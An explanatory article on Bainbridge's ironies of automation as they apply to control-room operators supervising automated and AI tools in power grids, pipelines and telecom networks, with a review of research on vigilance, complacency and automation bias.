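# Ironies of Automation for Operators Who Supervise AI-Run Infrastructure

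## What control-room operators do and what Bainbridge argued

Power grids, pipelines, chemical plants and computer networks all depend on people in control rooms, called operators. A controller is an automatic device or program that acts on the equipment, for example by holding a pressure or voltage near its target (though pipeline companies often use the word for the person). As controllers take on more of the routine work, operators spend more of their time watching and step in mainly when a controller fails or meets conditions its designers did not foresee.

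The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this division of labour is self-defeating, because it gives operators the hardest tasks and takes away the practice that would prepare them. By "irony" she meant a set of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expected. Researchers in aviation, process control and nuclear power have used the idea ever since, and it now appears in work on supervising AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) states that "oversight degrades the overseer" in its discussion of people who oversee AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves.

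### A shift in the control room

Operators staff a transmission control room around the clock to run the high-voltage part of a power grid. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes, as an example, a mid-sized room where a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor face a wall-sized diagram of the network. Each shift begins with a turnover checklist. In the United States, many operators once worked on line crews or ran reactors and power plants aboard navy ships, while those at RTE, the French grid company, are engineers.

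Operators monitor and control distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A SCADA system gathers voltages, currents, frequency, power flows and whether circuit breakers are open or closed (Noorazar, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020, *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid*). It displays these readings and sends the operator's commands to the equipment. Even a fairly small transmission company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds. Where SCADA isn't available, a crew drives to the equipment and operates it with a hand crank.

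An energy management system (EMS) combines SCADA with programs that interpret the measurements. NERC, which oversees reliability rules for North American grids, says an EMS is meant to keep operators aware of the state of the grid and let them control devices remotely. One program, the state estimator, fits the readings to a model of the whole network. Another, contingency analysis, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from that model and recalculates the flows to find which single loss would overload other equipment. NERC's standards require such an assessment every 30 minutes. Most companies run one every five minutes, and a single run for the western United States can cover more than 9,000 possible losses. The North American Transmission Forum's *Bulk Electric System Monitoring and Control* (2016) also lists generator control, management of reserve capacity and energy accounting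 as EMS functions.

When the analysis shows trouble ahead, the operator has to choose a remedy. Operators first try remedies that cost nothing, such as switching in a capacitor to raise the voltage, changing a generator's voltage setting, or opening or closing a line. Next they change which power stations run, which costs money, and in an emergency they cut off customers. Operators have 15 minutes to clear violations that threaten a whole region.

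According to Anderson and colleagues, experienced operators recognise a pattern from earlier events, settle on one action, imagine its effects and then check it with the EMS. They seldom compare a list of options. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe similar practice at RTE, where operators search for remedies largely by hand, test them in a simulator and rely mainly on experience. An operator who moves to an unfamiliar part of the grid can need months to learn it.

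Bainbridge opens with a remark from 1975 that counts electric power networks among "highly automated systems", while Anderson and colleagues, in 2024, find only a small amount of automation and say that people carry out most control actions, largely by talking to one another. The two descriptions fit different layers of the same system. Automatic controllers adjust generator output and protective relays disconnect overloaded equipment without human involvement, but operators still make the slower decisions about switching and generation, and they rely heavily on voice communication to do so. When the North American Transmission Forum surveyed companies on what they would need most if EMS and SCADA failed, voice communication took the top two places and contingency analysis came eighth of eleven.

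A pipeline operator also uses SCADA, but over a network with fewer branches. The operator monitors pressures, flow rates and the state of pumps and valves that may be hundreds of miles away, and can start or stop a pump and open or close a valve. The hard decisions involve ambiguous readings. A drop in pressure may mean a leak or column separation, which is a break in the flow of liquid where the line rises and falls with the terrain, and the two call for opposite responses.

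Operators in a network operations centre keep an internet, telephone or cloud service running. They watch traffic, error rates and failed links, and they reroute traffic, isolate faulty machines and reverse recent changes. Software already does much of this before anyone looks at a screen.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove that person from the system. She argues that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble, though she admits that the evidence is thin because people who had collected figures on it were reluctant to publish them. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they do not know how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The operator's main remaining duties are to check that the controller works properly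 and, when it does not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while beginners overshot and then overcorrected, so the output oscillated around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore handle the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble telling a fault in the plant from the effects of a clumsy correction. Because a takeover usually means something has already gone wrong, it requires more skill than average.

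A cruise-ship accident two decades later closely followed this pattern. Strauch, who took part in the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, describes it in his 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit, which made the ship's turns wider, and then left the second mate in charge of the bridge. The mate saw the ship swinging, switched to manual steering and made the swings worse. The ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Strauch thinks the accident fulfilled Bainbridge's prediction almost exactly, and the oscillation did. The mate clearly lacked knowledge of the settings, but nothing in Strauch's account shows that the mate had once steered better, so the case is weaker evidence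 that skills fade with disuse.

Bainbridge treats knowledge separately from manual skill and divides it into two kinds. One is long-term knowledge, the operator's understanding of how the process behaves, which operators can use to devise a new strategy when the usual ones fail. People retrieve this knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

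She calls the other kind working storage, meaning the operator's current picture of the process. It contains few raw readings and consists mostly of predictions and decisions already made that will be useful in the next few minutes or hours. On a grid, it might include the fact that one line is out for repair, the time the crew expects to finish, and a plan in case a neighbouring line fails first. Building this picture takes time. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking charge to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

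Later researchers call this condition being out of the loop, meaning that a machine is running the system and the operator no longer knows what the system is doing. Skill and long-term knowledge fade over months or years, and practice can restore them, but even the best-trained operator can lack working storage at any time, and earlier training cannot supply it.

Bainbridge points out that people can watch a source for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody must notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

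Bainbridge thinks a further difficulty is more serious. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than the operator, and now expects the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A computer can weigh more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place, the operator has no clear grounds for overruling the machine. She calls this checking "an impossible task". Contingency analysis is a mild example. Nobody can rework 9,000 cases in five minutes, so operators test the EMS with rules of thumb, such as whether the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out. That works because the physics is simple enough to check. Where it is not, Bainbridge would have the computer use methods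 and work at a pace that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Good automatic control can also hide a growing fault. Suppose a tank springs a slow leak. The controller opens the inlet valve further to hold the level, so the level on the screen stays normal until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge calls this camouflage. In 1985, for example, a Boeing 747 bound for San Francisco lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. Strauch writes that the autopilot held the course with ever larger corrections until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft, the 747 fell into a steep spiral, and the crew recovered only seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

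Voltage on a grid can deteriorate in a similar way. Generators with automatic regulators maintain it by supplying more reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage. Anderson and colleagues list generators that have run out of reactive power among the causes of low voltage. An operator who watches only the voltage will learn of the shortage late. Bainbridge wanted automatic controllers to track unusual movements of the process as well as correct them, and to fail obviously. Engineers often praise gradual decline in human performance, but it is a problem in a machine that somebody has to monitor.

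Bainbridge also considers how the job affects operators. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She takes this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, because operators who keep their skills know they can take over. Operators without those skills have a dull but highly responsible job, and no chance to acquire the abilities it demands.

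Bainbridge's remedies include periods of manual control and simulator practice, but she sees a limit to training, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't apply. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend this into a criticism of their whole field. They argue that procedures describe work as somebody imagined it, and that systems function because people deviate from procedures when actual conditions differ. Trying to make operators more uniform therefore threatens the adaptability that the system depends on.

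The last irony, Bainbridge suggested, is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice during normal work, but where they almost never have to intervene, the company has to provide that practice through training. This spending is hard to defend for a manager who automates to save on skilled labour.

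Bainbridge makes this argument in only a few pages. Much of it is reasoning from general psychology, supported by a handful of experiments and one anecdote about a night shift. Not all the experiments she cites count against automation. In one, by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. She objects specifically to jobs in which a person does nothing until the machine fails.

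### Stages and levels of automation

Most real systems divide the work between the operator and the computer, though Bainbridge mostly writes as if one or the other were in control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, describe this division by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do little or much of each stage. They use a ten-step scale for the choice of action. At the bottom, the human gets no help. Around the middle, the computer proposes one action and waits for approval, or gives the human a limited time to veto it. At the top, the computer decides and acts alone. The degree of automation is how much of all four stages together the machine performs.

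In a training example from Anderson and colleagues, three parallel power lines connect Seattle and Renton in a simulated grid, and one of them is out of service.

- **Acquiring information.** SCADA collects the flows and breaker positions and shows that each of the two remaining lines is near 70% of its thermal limit, the load at which it would overheat. Without SCADA, someone at the substation would read the meters and telephone.
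- **Analysing it.** An experienced operator asks what would happen if one more line failed. The survivor would have to carry both loads, 70% plus 70%, or 140% of its limit. Contingency analysis puts the figure at 134.8%, presumably because some of the power would find other routes. At that load relays would disconnect the last line too, and the failure could spread.
- **Choosing an action.** The operator might start generation near the customers, bring power in by another route or, at worst, cut some customers off. An advisory system would recommend one of these and leave the decision to a person.
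- **Carrying it out.** The operator sends a command through SCADA or telephones a power station. A closed-loop system would issue the command itself.

In most grid control rooms, the first two stages are already heavily automated and the third is not, so Bainbridge's ironies apply only partly to grid operators. Software that finds an overload takes away some practice at mental arithmetic, but operators still have to think about the network to fix the problem. If software also chose the remedy, they would lose that reason to think about the network. Marot and colleagues want such software, but they also worry that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on it and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when it fails.

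### What Strauch found unresolved

Strauch revisited Bainbridge's argument after more than three decades of accidents and research, and concluded that the ironies remained and would persist until someone could guarantee a system free of unforeseen faults. Until then, the public and regulators will want a human present, in the position Bainbridge described.

His most telling evidence is that pilots repeated the same error on newer and more sophisticated aircraft. Airliners crashed or ran off the runway in 1984, 2009 and 2013 after their pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control airspeed and failed to notice that it was no longer holding the speed they had chosen. Identical errors are rare in aviation because investigators study accidents thoroughly and circulate their findings worldwide.

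Strauch puts much of the blame on training. Designers keep adding functions because the technology allows it, and companies teach what the regulator requires because training costs money. A 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that in many cases pilots "train themselves during unsupervised line operations" (ordinary flights). The industry also had no common standard for how much manual operation was enough. The airline in the 2013 accident discouraged even occasional manual flying, a practice Bainbridge had recommended thirty years earlier.

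However, Strauch also reports that accidents became rarer. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States, but by 2017 whole years passed without one. Safety also improved at refineries and nuclear plants. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. This record is strong evidence against the view that automation makes systems more dangerous overall, if that is what the ironies are taken to mean. It is weaker evidence that operators now cope better when a controller fails, because more reliable controllers would reduce accidents even if operators had become worse at taking over.

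Strauch listed gaps in the research. Nobody had established how operators could get the full benefit of automation while staying alert and keeping their manual and mental skills, or which display would let them find the common cause of many simultaneous alarms. Regulators also had no way to learn about new technology early enough to write rules before companies put it to use.

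## Where AI advises or controls infrastructure today

Much of the power grid ran automatically long before anyone proposed AI for its control rooms. A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, when it detects a fault, opens the circuit breakers in a fraction of a second, far too fast for an operator to take part. Automatic generation control works over several seconds. It combines two errors, one in the power a region exports and one in the grid's frequency, into a single number called the area control error (ACE):

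ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number that sets how many megawatts the region should contribute for each tenth of a hertz the frequency drifts. Suppose B is −200, the region exports 480 megawatts instead of the scheduled 500, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60. The first term is −20 and the second subtracts another 40, so the region is 60 megawatts short. The program then signals power stations to raise their output, without any action by the operator.

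Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. Most inverters track the state of the grid in milliseconds and respond almost at once, according to the US energy regulator, FERC (2026). Some cut their output or disconnect during a disturbance because they aren't programmed to support the grid through it.

None of this equipment has to learn from data to do its job. AI is therefore usually added to a system that is already automated, where it takes over some of the forecasting, searching and judging that people still do.

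In a November 2024 white paper, NERC sorted the possible uses of AI on the grid into three modes. In active control, the AI acts directly on the grid. As a co-pilot, it works alongside the operator. In decision support, it supplies information and the operator decides. Only active control is closed-loop, and the other two are advisory.

NERC also warned that an AI system outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which people can rely on it, will hand over to the operator at the most dangerous moments. Severe storms and multiple equipment failures are rare, so a system trained on past data has few examples of them, and mistakes during these events do the most harm. Bainbridge made nearly the same argument about controllers that did not learn from data. The warning also applies to some extent to advisory systems, since Marot and colleagues worried about operators relying on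 recommendations.

### Power grids

Forecasting is the best-established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use at the company, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, which an operator needs to know before counting on them in the evening. The other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both tools update hourly and look ahead two hours, a day and a week. They average the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

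ERCOT also lists market anomaly detection among its deployed uses, but describes a tool still in development. Staff were relying on a program with fixed rules to find faulty prices, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The other uses in the paper are proposals. The most ambitious is a language model that would read the grid's measurements and recommend emergency actions, including cutting power to customers.

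Dziho (2026) gives a wider list of operational uses in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in the state. The list includes load forecasting, drone inspection of transmission lines, satellite monitoring of trees near lines, and dynamic line rating, which recalculates how much power a line can carry in current conditions. It mixes routine uses with trials, since the dynamic line rating example comes from a demonstration by the Californian utility PG&E. In Dziho's diagram of real-time AI use, an operator reviews the model's output before anyone makes a decision.

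One of Dziho's own small experiments shows why that review matters. Dziho trained a model to predict which junctions in a 180-junction test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 junctions that were at risk, so an operator who looked only at the junctions it flagged would have overlooked those five. Dziho presents the model as a proof of concept, built on a single snapshot of the network with no equipment failures.

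Surveys give a less precise picture. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, questioned 109 people in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, 58 of them from system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on that survey, which asked about AI that companies were using or considering, so it is a poor guide to what was actually running. The working group, led by Antoine Marot of the RTE study described earlier, chose five applications for their maturity and interest to the industry:

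- forecasting wind and solar output
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and drafting reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving overloaded lines

CIGRE is also concerned that people who oversee fewer decisions will understand less about their consequences. It bases this concern on a World Economic Forum warning about financial markets, where AI is already widespread, not on observations of grid operators.

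Other system operators were similarly cautious in 2024. PJM (2024), which runs the largest grid in the eastern United States, concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential would "not be fully realized overnight". *AI in Power Systems* (2024), by ISON, an international network of system operators, described automated decision support as a topic being scoped for research.

By 2025 some advisory tools had reached control-room staff. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, began piloting OATI Genie, an assistant for managing outages. When a company wants to take a line out of service or reports that one has failed, operators traditionally read structured data and free-text reports to work out the effect on the grid, often under time pressure. According to Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Genie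 extracts the relevant terms, matches each outage with SCADA, weather and map data, and gives the operator a plain-language summary. The operator still makes the decision, but bases it on a summary that may omit information.

Research prototypes also propose actions. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduced eGridGPT in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can test a remedy before recommending it. The US national laboratory that developed eGridGPT has since designed an alarm assistant, described in Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. In the example, many substations stop sending measurements during a flood of alarms. The assistant asks whether to restart the communications link, recalculate the power flows and change the output of power stations, and the operator answers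 yes or no to each. The assistant then warns of a possible energy emergency and displays the relevant NERC procedure.

This design sits near the middle of the ten-step scale of Parasuraman and colleagues. Its three questions carry very different risks. Recalculating the flows changes nothing on the grid, while moving generation does, yet the operator can approve either with a single keystroke. Kroposki gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of the load the assistant is meant to relieve. An operator that busy would have little time to check the assistant's reasoning before answering yes.

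### Closed-loop control on the grid

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory find that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous optimisation, but they cite Entergy Louisiana as a successful closed-loop case. The company uses smart meter data to predict which local transformers are close to failing, so crews can replace them first. Stewart and colleagues add that the system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by isolating faults and rerouting power automatically.

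Stewart and colleagues credit one AI system with both predicting failures and rerouting power, but only the rerouting is closed-loop control. They do not say how much of it depended on learned predictions, and automatic switches can isolate a damaged section and feed customers from another direction by following fixed rules. The case is good evidence that distribution networks, which carry power over the last few miles to customers, can reconfigure themselves without an operator, but weaker evidence that a learned controller is making the decision.

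Their inventory of commercial products, compiled in July 2025, also includes autonomous grid control, meaning AI that changes protection settings and responds to frequency and voltage by itself. The only product listed is Grid Aware, from Google's Tapestry project. The entry cites the developer's website, so this is a vendor's claim, with no named utility using the product for this purpose. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. Because a badly trained program could push the grid past its limits, some designs use a conventional physics calculation to check a neural network's proposed action before it is carried out.

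Stewart and colleagues suggest that high-consequence functions, such as autonomous protection, may need a manual fallback, while low-consequence ones, such as customers' energy reports, can be automated more. This is sensible, but a manual fallback works only if someone in the control room can still do the job by hand. They also observe that the grid's growing complexity could "condition humans to not understand the system on which the AI depends".

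The US government is now funding more ambitious tools through the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. One of its 26 challenges covers grid planning, connections, operations and security, and aims to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by up to 10%, according to Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*. The department announced nearly 300 projects on July 22, 2026. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) says the teams will "develop and demonstrate" AI-enabled scientific workflows, so these are still some way from routine use.

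Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the grid projects include tools to manage operations and support operators in real time. NLR (2026), the national laboratory behind eGridGPT, lists work on optimising an Alaskan utility among its 12 awards. Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million project that is mainly about planning. Its team has three years to develop a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours to show how the grid would cope with new loads. The model could change engineers' work considerably without changing what operators do during a shift.

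### Pipelines

Pipeline operators have long used software to look for leaks. The simplest method is a volume balance, which compares what enters a section of pipe with what leaves it and allows for any change in the amount stored inside:

unexplained loss = volume in − volume out − increase in volume stored

Suppose 10,000 barrels enter a pipeline in an hour, 9,940 leave, and the pipe holds 45 more than before because the pressure has risen. The remaining 15 barrels could be a small leak or a meter error. If the company has set the alarm threshold at 100 barrels, the operator gets no alert. A lower threshold would catch smaller leaks but also produce more false alarms.

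More elaborate systems simulate the flow continuously or detect the pressure wave that a rupture sends along the pipe. Machine learning can help distinguish a leak from a pump starting or a valve closing. In each of these methods, the software usually raises an alarm and a person decides whether to shut the line down. The calculation of stored volume is least reliable when the pipe is not full of liquid, as in column separation, so the software can be weakest when the operator most needs help telling column separation from a leak.

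In pump scheduling, a planning program searches for the combination of pumps that delivers the required volume at the lowest electricity cost while keeping the pressure within limits. It can give the operator a schedule to follow or send the settings directly to the pumps. In both cases, conventional devices stop a pump or relieve the pressure when it gets too high, without input from the scheduler or the operator.

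### Telecom networks

Telecom companies let software act alone more readily. Routers redirect traffic around a broken link without human approval, and mobile networks can adjust some of their own radio settings. The industry has a common scale for this automation, with six levels of autonomy defined by TM Forum, an association of telecom companies and their suppliers.

| Level | Name | What the system does |
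|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out the work |
| 1 | Assisted | Runs repetitive subtasks that people have set up in advance |
| 2 | Partial | Runs some equipment in a closed loop under certain conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Senses changes as they happen and adjusts itself within certain parts of the network |
| 4 | High | Predicts problems and acts on them across several parts of the network |
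| 5 | Full | Runs all services in all parts of the network throughout their life |

China Mobile, the world's largest mobile operator by subscribers, aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. A single level for a whole company can mislead, because one network may save power at its radio masts with almost no human involvement and still depend on engineers to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. The scale also measures how much the system does but not how well the remaining staff could take over. At Level 3, staff are in the position Bainbridge described, responsible for any conditions the system can't handle.

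Power companies run their own telecom networks to carry SCADA data. Southern California Edison has given the engineers in its network operations centre a chatbot called Orca, which draws on the company's telecom manuals to answer questions about equipment and help troubleshoot faults. It advises them but does not operate the network. Stewart and colleagues report that Orca has improved response times and helps to train new operators, but they rely on material from World Wide Technology, an IT company that presents Orca as a customer success. They call for strict validation of Orca's answers, which is harder for a trainee than for an engineer who learned the network before the company introduced the chatbot.

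### Which human tasks have changed

AI has most clearly changed the work that precedes a decision. Models now produce many forecasts and sort inspection photographs, and AI assistants are beginning to read outage reports and search manuals. On transmission grids, people still choose most remedies and make sure they are carried out.

Checking AI output has become a larger part of the operator's job, and companies have not made it easy. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done or why. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. ERCOT also attributes slow adoption partly to models that are hard to explain. It adds that it has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are prepared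 to build machine-learning tools. That knowledge makes them well placed to notice a physically implausible recommendation, at least while they keep practising the work themselves.

Security rules also slow the change. Kroposki notes that NERC's rules do not currently allow cloud services in this setting, so the laboratory designs its assistant to run on a company's own computers. Even so, the laboratory plans more automation for future control rooms, "especially in emergency condition". Emergencies are when operators most need help, but they are also among the few times operators still practise making hard decisions quickly.

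## Vigilance and complacency in quiet control rooms

Between emergencies, an operator who supervises an automatic controller has to notice when it stops doing its job. An operator who is watching the screen may miss a small change because their attention has drifted after an hour in which nothing happened. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals vigilance, and its decline during a watch the vigilance decrement. An operator may also be alert but busy with other work, such as planning tomorrow's outages, and not look at the controller's display because the controller has always been right. This is complacency if the operator checks less often than the controller's real failure rate warrants.

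Bainbridge mentioned both the vigilance decrement and complacency in a single paragraph, citing the research on vigilance and adding that operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, and some measures that reduce the vigilance decrement can make complacency worse.

### Mackworth's clock

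During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that German submarines made on their screens. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but missed more blips as a patrol went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

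Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second. About 12 times every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the observer had to report the jump. Observers caught roughly 85% of the jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and 75% in the second, and their detection rate then fell slightly until the end. Later researchers found a similar decline in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

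Mackworth's observers still reported more than seven in ten jumps at the end of two hours, so his figures are less stark than the half-hour limit Bainbridge drew from this research. How easy a signal is to see may matter more than how long someone has been watching. Teichner (1972) compared 37 vigilance studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended mainly on how well people detected the signal at the start.

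Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* also describes several ways Mackworth tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Another group watched the dial while waiting for instructions by telephone. They did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display that showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where Mackworth had told them to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

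### What changes during a watch

An observer may miss a signal because they saw nothing or because they saw something and decided not to report it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these causes.

Suppose an operator is watching for faults among harmless fluctuations. Each event on the screen gives the operator some amount of evidence that it is a fault. Harmless events produce a bell-shaped spread of evidence, and real faults produce another spread centred higher up. The two overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the amount of evidence the operator requires before reporting a fault, measured from the midpoint between the centres. Both can be calculated from the hit rate H, which is the share of real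 faults reported, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless events reported:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If an operator reports 84% of faults and 2.3% of harmless events early in a shift, z(H) is about 1 and z(F) is about −2, so d′ is about 3 and c is about 0.5.

An hour later the operator reports only 69% of faults. If false alarms have fallen too, to 0.6%, the z values are 0.5 and −2.5. Sensitivity is still 3, but the criterion has risen to 1. The operator can tell faults from fluctuations as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting a fault. If false alarms have stayed at 2.3%, sensitivity has dropped to 2.5, and the operator has become worse at telling the two apart.

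Psychologists have long disagreed about whether observers miss more signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, traces the dispute to two experiments published in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter but sensitivity did not fall, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, had concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline and often explained all of it. In 1979 Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

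A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then seemed to show that sensitivity falls in a much wider range of tasks. However, many of these experiments may have measured sensitivity badly. Observers in vigilance tasks raise very few false alarms, so when they become stricter about reporting a signal, their hits drop but their false alarm rate, already close to zero, barely changes. This looks like a loss of sensitivity.

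Thomson and colleagues tested this explanation in 2016 by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. Some people also saw words for other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets and so produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, the criterion still became stricter, but sensitivity no longer declined.

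Observers may also have lapses, short periods when they stop attending. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one recent study found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, but later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. A stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported change. Sensitivity may still fall in demanding tasks, and the review rejects the view that it never does.

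One explanation for the stricter criterion is that observers start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. This adjustment is reasonable because most odd readings are harmless when faults are rare, but it is risky if a missed fault does far more harm than an unnecessary phone call. Mackworth found that telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement. Operators in a quiet control room seldom get such feedback, because nobody knows they have missed a fault until it causes trouble.

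### Complacency and steady reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They gave 40 people four 30-minute sessions on a simplified flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a marker on a target and moved fuel between tanks, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected any that went out of range. Sometimes the system failed to act, and participants had to notice the fault and correct the gauge by hand.

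Some participants used a system that handled the same share of gauge faults throughout, while others used one whose reliability switched between about 88% and 56% every ten minutes. Participants with the constant system noticed about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the changing system.

When the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the machine's reliability varied. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read. Participants who also had the other tasks missed failures because they were busy and had come to rely on the machine to monitor the gauges.

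A missed failure does not by itself prove that an operator was complacent. If a controller almost never fails and the operator has urgent work elsewhere, the operator may be right to check it rarely, and will then miss a few failures. But the automatic system in this experiment failed on at least one in eight gauge faults, so a detection rate of 33% suggests that people were checking too little.

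Real controllers fail much less often than that. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with only one failure in a 30-minute session. Among participants doing a simple monitoring task or several tasks at once, more noticed the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who only monitored a complex display did equally well in both periods. Detection of even a single failure can therefore decline over time, depending on the task.

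Bainbridge had already rejected the idea of making controllers less consistent to keep operators alert, which the 1993 result might suggest. She argued that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. More failures would also mean more faults that operators could miss.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency mainly as a result of how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch everything, and neglecting a manual task causes visible problems, while neglecting the automated one usually doesn't. The operator therefore checks the automated task less often, and each uneventful shift makes checking seem even less necessary, until the controller fails.

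They apply a similar account to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. This bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the aid raised no warning, as could happen at the junctions that Dziho's voltage model missed. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for instance by answering yes when an alarm assistant recommends an unsuitable change in generation.

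According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. In a 2005 simulation with working air traffic controllers, Metzger and Parasuraman found that an automatic aid helped the controllers detect aircraft on conflicting paths when it was accurate. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were worse at detecting it than when they worked without an aid.

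Training may still reduce the problem if trainees see the aid fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis, which measures complacency more directly than counting missed failures. Participants generally checked too little, but those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more. This suggests that ordinary practice is ineffective partly because the computer is nearly always right during practice sessions.

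Thackray and Touchstone, in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, found no clear loss of detection among people who monitored simulated air traffic with a computer aid, compared with people who had no aid. Their participants were mainly monitoring, with little other work to compete for their attention, so the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account. It also shows that reliable automation alone is not enough to produce complacency.

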